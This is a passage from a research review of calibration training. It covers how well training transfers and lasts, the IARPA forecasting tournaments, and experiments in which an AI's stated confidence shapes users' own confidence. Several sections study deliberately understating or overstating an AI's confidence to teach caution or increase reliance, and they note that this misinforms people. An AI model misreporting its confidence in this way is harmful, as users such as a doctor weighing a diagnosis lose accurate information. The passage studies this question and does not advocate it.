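The app that Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested also used generic training rather than questions about the subject of the final test. The business students made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks, and the more challenging version of the training modestly improved their Brier scores and their calibration.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this as a sign that generic training can carry over to other subjects and can work without an expert instructor. But they call the result a proof of concept because the effect was modest. Football games are hard to predict, so forecasters can improve their scores just by avoiding extreme probabilities. The result therefore does not show that the students got better at telling their good forecasts from their bad ones.

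The feedback that Martin and Mandel tested did not improve calibration even on the kind of question used in training, so there was no improvement to carry over to other subjects.

### The dispute over self-monitoring

Greater caution could explain most of the gains described so far, but not the results of Carpenter and colleagues, whose trained participants became more confident. Their experiment is the main evidence that better self-monitoring can carry over from one kind of task to another.

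Participants first took perception tests, in which they chose the brighter of two images, and memory tests, in which they chose the image they had seen before. Some tests used shapes and others used words. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 ("very low") to 4 ("very high"). They then had eight training sessions on the perception task, with either shapes or words, and finally repeated the original tests.

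Each training session had 270 judgements, with feedback after every 27. The 29 people in the trained group earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, while the 32 in the control group earned points for the level of difficulty they reached. The researchers kept accuracy at about 75% on most tasks by adjusting the difficulty, so a change in skill could not explain the results.

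After training, the trained group's calibration scores improved by similar amounts on perception and memory, and for both shapes and words. But this score is 1 minus the Brier score, so it combines calibration and discrimination. When the researchers analysed average confidence and metacognitive efficiency (meta-d'/d') separately, they could not tell whether either gain carried over to memory. Efficiency on the memory task was already high before training, which may have left little room for improvement.

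Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, questioned whether self-monitoring had improved. They noticed that between the first test and the first training session, participants began to earn rewards for their performance, and the trained group received a new explanation of the confidence scale.

The training scored "very low confidence" as certainty of being wrong, although in the first test that rating naturally meant a guess. The table compares this scoring with the version Rouy and colleagues later used to correct the problem. Higher scores are better.

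| Rating | Original: chance of being right | Original: score if right / wrong | Corrected: chance of being right | Corrected: score if right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 / 1 | 50% | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.56 / 0.89 | 67% | 0.89 / 0.56 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.89 / 0.56 | 83% | 0.97 / 0.31 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 / 0 | 100% | 1 / 0 |

Under the original scoring, ratings of 1 and 2 make sense only when people think they have probably chosen the wrong image, which rarely happens in such tasks. Participants could therefore raise their scores by giving higher ratings, without any self-monitoring. Someone who is right 75% of the time would average 0.64 by always answering 2 and 0.81 by always answering 3. The same strategy would work in the memory test, which used the same four ratings.

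This explains how the calibration score could rise and carry over, but it doesn't explain the gain in efficiency. Rouy and colleagues suggest that people who use only the top two ratings have one boundary to track instead of three. These people may apply it more consistently, which would make their self-monitoring look better.

Carpenter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they raised the confidence ratings from the first test, which improved the calibration score but lowered efficiency. They concluded that a general rise in confidence could not have caused the gain in efficiency. But raising ratings is different from using them more consistently, so the simulation does not rule out Rouy and colleagues' explanation.

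The two groups of researchers also disagree about when the gain occurred. Carpenter and colleagues describe a gradual rise in efficiency over the eight training sessions, as one would expect from learning. Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that efficiency had already risen by the first training session, with no significant further gain relative to the control group. The trained group's confidence jumped within the first five judgements of that session, before the first round of points.

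The jump in confidence is strong evidence that something other than practice changed people's ratings. The evidence against a later gain in efficiency is weaker. Rouy and colleagues measured it with Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. The factor was 0.39 when they compared the first training session with the last, and 0.27 when they compared the first session with the final test. Both only mildly favour no further gain. A comparison across all eight training sessions gave 2.5, which mildly favours a difference between the groups.

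Rouy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and a consistent scale. Efficiency did not improve relative to the original control group. The Bayes factor was 0.17, so the data were about six times more likely if the training had no effect than if it had one. Efficiency again changed most at a later point than confidence did, even though it did not rise overall. The late change in the original experiment is therefore not good evidence of learning.

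The replication included only 18 people. The researchers had planned to stop recruiting once the Bayes factor rose above 5 or fell below 0.2, which happened at the first check. That stopping rule is legitimate, but a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

The replication also had no new control group. All 18 participants received the training, and the researchers compared them with the original experiment's control group, who had earned no rewards in the first session. Rewards may have made the new participants try harder from the start. Their efficiency in the first session was somewhat higher than the original trained group's, though this could be chance. Rouy and colleagues acknowledge that the new participants may have had little room to improve. A larger experiment that randomly assigned people to training or a control group, and rewarded both throughout, would be a fairer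 test.

After the replication, the original experiment is no longer good evidence that training improves self-monitoring, so it can't show that such an improvement carries over to memory. The replication doesn't prove that self-monitoring is impossible to train. But the original data give a further reason to doubt that gains carry over, because people who improved more on perception did not reliably improve more on memory. Kelly and Mandel found a similar lack of correlation between their analysts' gains on two kinds of question.

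### Near and far transfer

The evidence for near transfer is better than for far transfer, but most of it concerns the general level of confidence. People who learn to be more cautious, or to use a rating scale differently, can do the same on another task with a similar format. None of these experiments gives convincing evidence that feedback improves discrimination on an untrained task.

Perception and memory are different abilities, but the transfer was between similar tests. In both, participants chose between two images on a screen and used the same four ratings. Carpenter and colleagues say further work is needed to find out whether their training would help with unrelated tasks. The engineering test was closer to a real use of calibration training because it covered the students' own subject, but its results were inconclusive. Its questions were also general enough for students in any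 year and did not test an engineer's core skills.

Some evidence suggests that methods other than feedback can improve self-monitoring. Rouy and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Baird and colleagues in which two weeks of meditation training made people's confidence in their memories more accurate. But the title of Baird's paper calls the improvement "domain-specific", so the experiment is not evidence of far transfer either.

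For now, general training is most likely to help people who are overconfident in their own work. An AI assistant could not tell from a general-knowledge quiz alone whether a doctor was overconfident at work. It would have to compare the doctor's confidence in actual diagnoses with how often those diagnoses were correct.

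## How long the effects of training last

Suppose someone takes a calibration course in January and is still well calibrated in December. There are three possible explanations:

- **The effect persisted on its own.** They remembered the lesson without any further practice.
- **Continuing feedback kept it up.** They would have slipped back into old habits if they had stopped seeing their results.
- **Repeated training renewed it.** The effect faded, but they took the course again during the year.

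If the effect of training persists on its own, an AI assistant would need to train its users only once. Otherwise it would have to keep showing them their results or repeat the training from time to time.

### Retests without practice

The most direct way to find out whether an effect persists on its own is to train people, leave them alone for months, and test them again. Such retests of calibration are very rare, and among the experiments described so far, only Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up was one. Most of the others tested people during training or soon after, as Kelly and Mandel did with their analysts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected forecasts for 11 weeks, but the forecasters could see the results of the games throughout. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) notes that most research on reducing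 overconfidence has covered short periods, usually no longer than a laboratory session.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees were still less confident than untrained people three months to a year after training. This suggests that a general habit of caution can last for months, although the follow-up included only 15 trainees.

Retests of related abilities have had mixed results. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) retested 342 people five months after training them to recognize AI-generated faces. Their accuracy was generally close to its level just after the training. The largest average drop for any combination of training and image type was 7.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

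In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an AI led people through a conversation meant to make them more intellectually humble. Their gain in humility over a control group was about 0.4 standard deviations, both immediately afterwards and 14 days later. But *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) found no lasting gain in critical thinking from a single session with a tool for spotting propaganda. A week later, participants who had used the tool did not consistently do better than the others when they all read a new article without it.

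None of these results is about calibration. People can remember what fake faces look like without knowing how often they mistake one for a real face, and they can become humbler without learning which of their beliefs to doubt.

### Four years of forecasting tournaments

The largest long-term experiment on training took place in a series of forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored them to find better ways of predicting world events. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy by a certain date, and could update their forecasts until each question closed.

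Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years of the tournament in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Their group, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes at the start of the forecasting year, and people could review it at any time. It taught them to consider how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for biases such as overconfidence. It also included a short test on which they stated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been.

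*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports results for all four years. The table shows average Brier scores for people who worked alone. These scores run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 because the tournament used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement, everyone | Improvement, newcomers | Improvement, returning forecasters |
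|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% | 10–11% | – |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 7% | – |

The first year has two figures because the researchers tested two courses, one on probability and one on imagining different scenarios. They later combined the courses.

The training took less than an hour, but the trained forecasters were more accurate than the untrained ones at both the beginning and the end of each tournament, which lasted about nine months. Moore and colleagues analysed the first three years and found that training also reduced overconfidence by a similar amount throughout the year.

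However, the forecasters also received feedback all year, which Moore and colleagues think may have helped the trained forecasters stay well calibrated. The researchers updated everyone's Brier score whenever a question closed and ranked forecasters on a leaderboard.

Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained forecasters received it too and did not catch up. People in their third year of forecasting were also about as well calibrated as people in their first. One possible reason is that people can't tell from a Brier score whether they are overconfident, while trained forecasters had been warned that they might be. Feedback might then help people keep a habit they learned in training, even if they could not have learned it from feedback alone. To test this, researchers would need a group of trained forecasters who never saw their scores.

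### Repeated training and dropout

The results from later years are harder to interpret, because returning forecasters stayed in the same group. The researchers revised the training every year, so returning members of the trained group probably took it again. If so, their lead in the third year can't show how long the effects of the original training lasted.

The results for newcomers better show the effect of a single round of training. Trained newcomers did better than untrained ones in each of the last three years, but none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. Training made a bigger difference among returning forecasters. Repeated training might explain this, but so might chance or differences in who came back. In the fourth year, 207 of the 233 forecasters in the comparison were new, so that year's result provides almost no evidence about effects that last longer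 than one tournament.

Mellers and colleagues came close to testing whether the effects of training last into a second year without more training. At the start of the second year, they randomly assigned people who had taken the scenario course to either probability training or no training. Comparing those who got no training with people who had never taken a course could have shown whether the year-old course still helped, but the researchers counted both groups as untrained.

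Dropout may also have affected the results. Chang and colleagues left out anyone who forecast on 30 or fewer questions in a year, and the tournament did not invite those people back. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but that may change if training affects who stays. In the first year, trained people forecast on fewer questions. The experimental groups started with 177 people on average, but the first-year comparison includes 152 untrained people and 119 and 113 from the two courses. If all three groups began at about the average size, this cutoff removed about a third of the trained people and a seventh of the untrained. Training would then look more effective than it was if the people who dropped out were mostly poor forecasters.

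This objection does not apply to the first-year analysis by Mellers and colleagues, which included nearly everyone they had assigned and still found that training improved accuracy. It is more serious for the later years, when many forecasters had already passed the cut at least once. The researchers also moved the top 2% of forecasters into a separate group after the first year, but they did this for trained and untrained people alike.

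### What the training changed

Moore and colleagues estimated that forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points overall, and by about 1 point among trained people who worked in teams. The table compares the groups' confidence and accuracy. Accuracy is how often the outcome that a forecaster considered most likely happened.

| Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
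|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training lowered confidence by about 1.5 points and raised accuracy by a little under 1 point, whether people worked alone or in teams. Most of the reduction in overconfidence therefore came from lower confidence, as in the laboratory studies. Forecasters in every group were still overconfident when they were most certain. Across all groups, they made 7.8% of their forecasts with complete certainty, and only 84% of those came true.

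Mellers and colleagues measured calibration error and discrimination separately and found that the training improved both in each of the first two years. The evidence was much stronger for discrimination, which most laboratory training with feedback has failed to improve. The effects on calibration error were close to the threshold for statistical significance.

The training taught methods for predicting events, so these results don't show that the forecasters got better at self-monitoring. The training was more like Stone and Opel's art history lecture than a graph of one's own calibration. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which methods they had used. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts based on comparison with similar past events were the most accurate, though people may have used this method mainly on questions where it worked well.

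The forecasters' written explanations also suggest that the training changed their methods. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score these explanations for signs of 60 patterns of reasoning. The researchers compared 214 newcomers who had received probability training with 199 who had not, using 50 of the patterns and adjusting for length because trained forecasters wrote longer explanations. Training significantly increased five patterns, including statistical reasoning and reliance on facts. It did not significantly change how often people expressed extreme confidence.

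In this sample, training changed how people reasoned but did not make them noticeably more accurate. Over the last three years combined, trained and untrained newcomers were almost equally accurate, whereas Chang and colleagues found gains of 3 to 10% among newcomers in the same years. The results may differ because Karvetski and colleagues included people who made few forecasts, whose scores are noisier. Excluding those people may also have made the training look more effective than it was. It is therefore uncertain how much a single round of training helped newcomers after the first year.

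The analysis of explanations can't show whether the new habits faded, because it used averages over a whole season. But the forecasters could practise them on every new question, for example by looking up how often similar events had happened. Trained forecasters also updated more often, especially in the third year, when they made 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained forecasters. People who take a course and then rarely make forecasts might lose these habits sooner.

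### Professions with regular feedback

Some professionals get feedback on their judgements throughout their careers. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained. An expert bridge player who estimates the chance of winning enough tricks finds out within minutes. Mellers and colleagues cite studies showing that both groups are well calibrated, as are racetrack bettors. Political experts in a long-term study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock rarely got prompt feedback. Moore and colleagues report that these experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, and by more than 20 points on long-term forecasts in their own field.

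These examples fit the idea that continuing feedback keeps people calibrated, but selection could produce the same pattern. Bridge players who misjudge their chances lose more often and may give up before they become experts. Bettors who misjudge their chances lose money. Weather services may hire people who are already good with probabilities. If poorly calibrated people leave, those who remain will be well calibrated even if none of them learned anything from feedback.

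The tournaments suggest that selecting good forecasters can greatly improve a group's calibration. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own. In the second year, the superforecasters were much better calibrated than trained people in ordinary teams. Working with other top forecasters probably helped, but forecasting skill is also fairly stable. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.70 between people's accuracy in one season and in the next, using a measure that also gave credit for answering more questions.

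Weather forecasters can also draw on records of thousands of similar days, while someone predicting the fall of a government has few similar cases. This difference makes scores hard to compare across professions. Moore and colleagues compare the weather forecasters' average Brier score of 0.13 for next-day rain with their own forecasters' 0.14 in the last week before a question closed. But Brier scores depend partly on how predictable the events are, and many political questions are nearly settled by their last week, so similar scores don't show that the two groups were equally well calibrated.

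To separate learning from selection, researchers would have to measure people's calibration when they enter a profession and track those who leave. They would also have to measure the calibration of experienced people after feedback stops, since good calibration during a career with frequent feedback doesn't show how long it would last without it.

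## What people learn from the confidence an AI states

Training with feedback requires knowing the right answers. An AI system can provide a different signal when they aren't known, because many systems calculate a probability for every answer they give. An image classifier might rate one blood cell as 86% likely to be cancerous and the next as 55%. People who see hundreds of these numbers may start to give similar probabilities themselves, even when they work without the AI.

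Psychologists call this confidence alignment, and they first observed it between people. When partners in an experiment could see each other's confidence, their average levels became more similar, and the effect could persist when they went back to working alone. Li and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with AI. They think the main cause is imitation, which people may not notice. The AI in their experiment did not adjust to its users, so any alignment had to come from users changing their own confidence.

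Alignment changes people's confidence without changing how often they are right, so it improves calibration only if it moves their confidence closer to their own accuracy.

### Income predictions with a confident AI

Li and colleagues asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and gave their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was neither over- nor underconfident overall. Participants were right 64% of the time without its help.

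The researchers measured alignment as the gap between a participant's average confidence and the AI's. The gap shrank when the AI joined in (d = 0.42) and, after participants went back to working alone, was still smaller than at the start (d = 0.30). Participants' accuracy did not change significantly, so getting better at the task does not explain their increased confidence.

The AI's role made no significant difference. Some participants saw its advice and then made the final decision. For others, the computer picked whichever answer was given with more confidence. The rest only watched the AI decide, and their confidence in their own predictions still changed.

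Half of the participants were told after every prediction whether they had been right, and this feedback weakened the alignment. Without it, the gap between participants' confidence and the AI's was significantly smaller in the last stage than in the first (d = 0.41). With feedback, the difference was not significant (d = 0.18). Feedback showed people their own accuracy, which for most of them was well below the AI's stated confidence.

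Li and colleagues sorted participants by whether they were overconfident and whether they were more confident than the AI. The table shows the numbers for the stage in which participants worked with the AI.

| Participant | Number | Effect of moving towards the AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, less confident than the AI | 201 | Worse calibration |
| Overconfident, more confident than the AI | 25 | Better calibration |
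| Underconfident, less confident than the AI | 44 | Better at first, worse if they move too far |
| Underconfident, more confident than the AI | 0 | Worse calibration |

About three quarters of the participants were in the first row, so the AI's example pulled them in the wrong direction. In that group, people whose confidence was closer to the AI's had larger calibration errors (r = −0.80, after adjusting for accuracy). But this correlation is nearly a mathematical necessity. If two overconfident people are equally accurate and both are less confident than the AI, the one whose confidence is closer to the AI's must be more overconfident. The correlation confirms which direction would be harmful, but it is not separate evidence that the AI caused the harm.

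The experiment also had no group that worked without an AI, or with a less confident one. Practice or having help might have made people more confident anyway. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) randomly gave some people AI advice on planning an event, which made them more confident in how they had planned it. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise in confidence could not explain. However, some scores would have fallen by chance. A stronger test would change only the confidence that the AI states.

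### One AI shown in three ways

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports a test of this kind from November 2026. The researchers showed 300 novices images of white blood cells and asked them for the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the cells were blasts. The experiment used only images that three specialists had all classified the same way.

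After studying 40 labelled examples, the participants went through three phases:

1. They judged 100 images and saw the true cell type after each one.
2. They judged 100 more images and saw the AI's prediction after each one instead of the true cell type.
3. They took an unaided test of 180 images, with no AI and no feedback. The main results come from 120 of these judgements, which exclude images that participants had already judged.

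The AI was an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers told everyone so. It was unusually cautious for such an accurate system because of how its developers had trained it. Its training labels were not simply "blast" or "non-blast" but average probabilities from skilled human annotators, so it had learned to be about as uncertain as people are. The researchers randomly assigned 100 participants to each of three displays:

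- The cautious display showed the AI's original probabilities. They were too moderate for a system that was right 94% of the time, and their calibration error was 0.036.
- The recalibrated display showed the same predictions with more extreme probabilities, which matched the AI's real accuracy much better. On more than 80% of the images it gave a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%. Its calibration error was 0.005.
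- The category display showed only "blast" or "non-blast".

The recalibration stretched all the probabilities with one formula, so the two probability displays ranked the images the same way, were equally accurate, and differed only in the level of confidence they showed.

The next table compares the first phase with the unaided test. For accuracy, any probability above 50% counts as an answer of "blast". A higher slope means less extreme probabilities, as explained below.

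| Display | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% | 0.291 → 0.547 |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% | 0.275 → 0.276 |
| Category | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% | 0.285 → 0.333 |

Calibration improved only in the group shown the cautious display, where the average gap between people's stated probabilities and the true frequencies fell from about 21 percentage points to 16. That group's reduction in calibration error was 0.021 larger than the category group's (95% interval 0.008 to 0.034) and 0.026 larger than the recalibrated group's (0.013 to 0.039).

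The change was large enough to make people's probabilities useful. Half of the cells were blasts, so outcome variance was 0.25, which is also the Brier score of someone who answers 50% every time. In the first phase, calibration error was larger than discrimination in all three groups, so the average participant would have done better by always answering 50%. On the test, combining the average components gives Brier scores of about 0.22 for the cautious group, 0.26 for the recalibrated group and 0.27 for the category group, so only the cautious group did better than always answering 50%.

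This experiment randomly assigned participants to displays, so it is much better evidence than Li and colleagues' that the stated confidence itself matters. However, after every 50 images in the first two phases, participants also saw how likely they would have been to win a $4 bonus with their Brier score, so the experiment did not fully isolate the effect of the AI's numbers. Everyone got this feedback, so it can't explain the difference between the groups, but it may have encouraged people to copy the cautious numbers.

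### What a stated 90% meant

The slope in the table comes from the linear in log-odds model. This model describes how often an event really happens when a person gives it a certain probability. It works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 90% means odds of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1. If p is the stated probability and q is the real frequency, the model is:

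ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The intercept, β, shows whether people's probabilities are generally too low or too high. It is above zero if they tend to underestimate the chance of a blast. The slope, α, shows whether their probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean perfect calibration. If the slope is below 1, the stated probabilities are too extreme, and the real frequencies are closer to 50%. If it is 0, the stated probabilities carry no information.

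An example with the intercept set to zero shows what the change in slope meant. If someone rates a cell as 90% likely to be a blast, the odds they give are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.197.

- Before the AI, the slope was 0.291, and 0.291 × 2.197 = 0.639. This is the logarithm of 1.9, so the real odds were 1.9 to 1, or about 65%.
- On the test, the slope was 0.547, and 0.547 × 2.197 = 1.202. The real odds were 3.3 to 1, or about 77%.

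The same calculation gives the real meaning of other stated probabilities:

| Stated probability | Real frequency before | Real frequency after |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 61% |
| 90% | 65% | 77% |
| 99% | 79% | 93% |

Participants' stated probabilities were therefore still far too extreme after the training. The intercept also changed slightly, from 0.126 to −0.034. With the intercept included, a stated 90% corresponded to an actual frequency of about 68% before the training and 76% after, so the gain at that end of the scale was somewhat smaller than it would be without the intercept.

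The benefit also varied a lot between people. The standard deviation of individual changes in slope was 0.263 in the cautious group, about the same as the average change of 0.260. If these changes follow a normal distribution, as the researchers' model assumes, about one person in six did not improve.

### Whether people learned which cells were hard

The participants' self-monitoring improved only if they learned from the AI's probabilities which cells were hard to classify. They could instead have moved all their probabilities towards 50%, whatever the cell looked like.

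Discrimination improved slightly in the group that saw the cautious display, but not clearly more than in the other groups. Its gain was 0.006 larger than the category group's, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.014. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

The researchers then used a more complete test, based on an idea the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951. Suppose a person gives each cell in a group a 65% chance of being a blast, and 65% of the cells are blasts. If the person learns to split the group into halves, one with 80% blasts and one with 50%, and gives those probabilities instead, their average stays at 65% but their judgements are more spread out. Statisticians call this a mean-preserving spread. If both sets of judgements are well calibrated, the more spread-out set is at least as good for every decision someone might base on it, and Blackwell called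 such a set "more informative".

Discrimination is a weaker test because it reduces the whole spread to one number. The researchers show this with two imaginary systems, both perfectly calibrated. In the table, "value" is the average benefit to someone who treats everyone whose probability of being ill is above a threshold. With a threshold of 25%, treating an ill person gains 0.75 points and treating a healthy person loses 0.25. With a threshold of 50%, the gain and the loss are both 0.5.

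| System | Probabilities it gives | Discrimination | Value at 25% | Value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% or 100% for one sixth of cases each, 50% for the rest | 0.083 | 0.292 | 0.083 |
| B | 21% for half of cases, 79% for the other half | 0.083 | 0.269 | 0.144 |

The two systems have the same discrimination, but A is better for a doctor who treats at low probabilities and B is better for one who waits for stronger evidence, so neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

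To apply the test, the researchers first used the log-odds model to convert each stated probability to the probability it actually corresponded to, which cancels out any general change in caution. If participants had only become more cautious, a cell that would have got 90% before the AI would get about 76% afterwards. Both figures correspond to 65%, the first under the old slope and the second under the new one, so the corrected judgement would stay the same. If participants had learned which cells were hard, the corrected judgements would be more spread out than before.

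They were very slightly more spread out, and the change looked no bigger in the two groups that saw probabilities than in the category group, which wasn't told how certain the AI was. People seem to have learned a general level of certainty from the cautious display, and little or nothing about individual cells. The evidence for this is weaker than for the gain in calibration, because the researchers compared the curves by eye and had not planned the analysis in advance. The interval for discrimination is also consistent with a small benefit.

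Most earlier calibration training produced the same general shift towards caution. The AI produced it without an instructor or personal advice, but it did not overcome the main limit of that training. The researchers suggest that to learn which cases are hard, people may need an AI that responds to their particular errors.

All three phases of the experiment used the same blood cell task and took place in one session, which lasted about an hour on average. It is therefore unknown whether the participants would have been more cautious on other tasks, or on the same task a week later.

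### Why one AI helped and the other did not

Most people in both experiments were overconfident at the start, so the effect of aligning with an AI depended on whether it was more or less confident than they were. Alignment tended to harm calibration with the income AI, which was more confident than most of its users, and improved it with the cautious blood-cell AI, which was less confident than its users.

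Suppose that people move their confidence a third of the way towards the AI's, and that their accuracy stays the same.

| Person | Starting confidence | With an AI at 90% | With an AI at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 65% of the time | 75% (10 points over) | 80% (15 over) | 70% (5 over) |
| Right 80% of the time | 70% (10 points under) | 77% (3 under) | 67% (13 under) |

This calculation does not include the AI's own accuracy. An AI that states 90% confidence may be perfectly calibrated and still worsen the overconfident person's calibration, because that person is right much less often than the AI. An AI that states 60% helps the overconfident person and harms the underconfident one. Kelly and Mandel's intelligence analysts, who were underconfident on true/false statements, might have become less well calibrated if they had seen an AI state cautious confidence levels. Li and colleagues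 suggest adjusting the AI's stated confidence to suit the user, for example by giving overconfident people a less confident AI.

Imitation alone does not explain why the recalibrated display left participants' slope unchanged. The display was more extreme than their own answers, so imitating it should have made them more extreme, just as Li and colleagues' participants became more confident. They may have had little room to move, since nearly half of their answers were already at most 10% or at least 90%. They had also just judged 100 images with the right answers shown, and Li and colleagues found that such feedback weakens alignment. An experiment that started with underconfident people, or left out the feedback, could show whether a very certain display does harm.

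Giving people a number they can copy may also matter. An AI can show doubt without a number, for example by declining to answer, but *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found no evidence that this changed how confident people were in their own answers before they saw the AI's advice.

### Stated confidence as help with a decision

Most designers instead show an AI's confidence to help people decide when to take its advice. For that, the confidence must generally be higher for the AI's right answers than for its wrong ones.

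Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who judged which colour of dot was most common in a short animation. Four versions of the AI were each right 66% of the time but differed in discrimination, measured as AUC. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Participants' accuracy before advice | After advice |
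|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The last row describes a fifth AI that was no more accurate than the participants. It still helped them as much as the best of the other AIs, because they could tell from its confidence when to rely on it.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report an even larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI, scripted to be right on 10 of them. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. After the advice, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points on puzzles where it was "miscalibrated".

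In this experiment, "calibrated" meant that the AI was highly confident and right, or unconfident and wrong. "Miscalibrated" meant the reverse. The conditions therefore differed in whether high confidence went with right answers, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. The confidence labels were also more extreme than a real system's would be. On the calibrated puzzles, anyone who accepted all the high-confidence advice and rejected the rest would always have been right about when to trust the AI. The two conditions also used different puzzles, presented in a fixed order, so some of the gap could be due to difficulty.

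The results still show that people respond strongly to stated confidence. They often gave up a right answer when the AI gave a wrong one with high confidence, and they usually kept a wrong answer when the AI gave the right one with low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues warn that professionals may hesitate to act on correct advice when an AI understates its confidence.

In two experiments reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people relied too little on the advice of an AI that understated its confidence, and so their accuracy improved less.

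Overstating an AI's confidence can even help. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made an AI look more confident than it should have been, for instance by showing 80% instead of 70%, on four tasks that included recognizing sarcasm and dating paintings. People's final accuracy was about 2 to 6% higher than with the original numbers, according to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The AI was better at these tasks than its users, but they tended to ignore its advice when it came with a moderate probability.

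Fregosi and colleagues see their results as partly at odds with this finding, but the two experiments changed different things. Vodrahalli and colleagues raised the AI's stated confidence in both its right and its wrong answers, so higher confidence could still indicate better advice, whereas Fregosi and colleagues used miscalibrated labels that showed higher confidence for worse advice. Overstating confidence also helps only when people trust the AI too little. If the AI were worse than its users, the same change would cause them to make more mistakes.

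### Informing people and teaching them

People made better use of a good AI when it exaggerated its confidence, but they learned to be less sure of themselves when it understated its confidence. The best display for a decision can therefore be the opposite of the best display for learning, with an honest display between the two.

The conflict will probably grow as AI systems improve. A well-calibrated system that is nearly always right has to give probabilities close to 0 or 100%, which set a poor example for a novice who is right 70% of the time. Seeing a perfect system's probabilities would be the same as being told the right answers, a form of outcome feedback, which often fails to teach calibration.

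An obvious objection to understating an AI's certainty is that it misinforms people. Suppose a doctor is 80% confident in a diagnosis but right only 70% of the time in such cases. The AI disagrees and is right 94% of the time, but its display shows 75% in order to teach caution. The doctor compares 80% with 75% and keeps the original diagnosis. If the display had shown 94%, the doctor would have had good reason to switch. Learning caution might help the doctor with later diagnoses, but this patient is more likely to be misdiagnosed.

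People may be able to learn to interpret an AI's stated confidence even when it is consistently too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged over 50 rounds whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and found out after each round whether it had been. With an underconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 88% in the last ten. With an overconfident AI it rose from 55% to 87%, and with an undistorted one from 62% to 86%. The distortions didn't reduce final accuracy as long as higher confidence still meant a better chance of being right. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right, accuracy reached only 69%.

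Few users of a real system have the conditions these participants had. The participants found out immediately whether the AI was right, whereas a user who rarely learns the outcome could not work out that an AI stating 75% confidence is right 94% of the time. The AI's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. The task gave participants no other information, so they had no real opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's.

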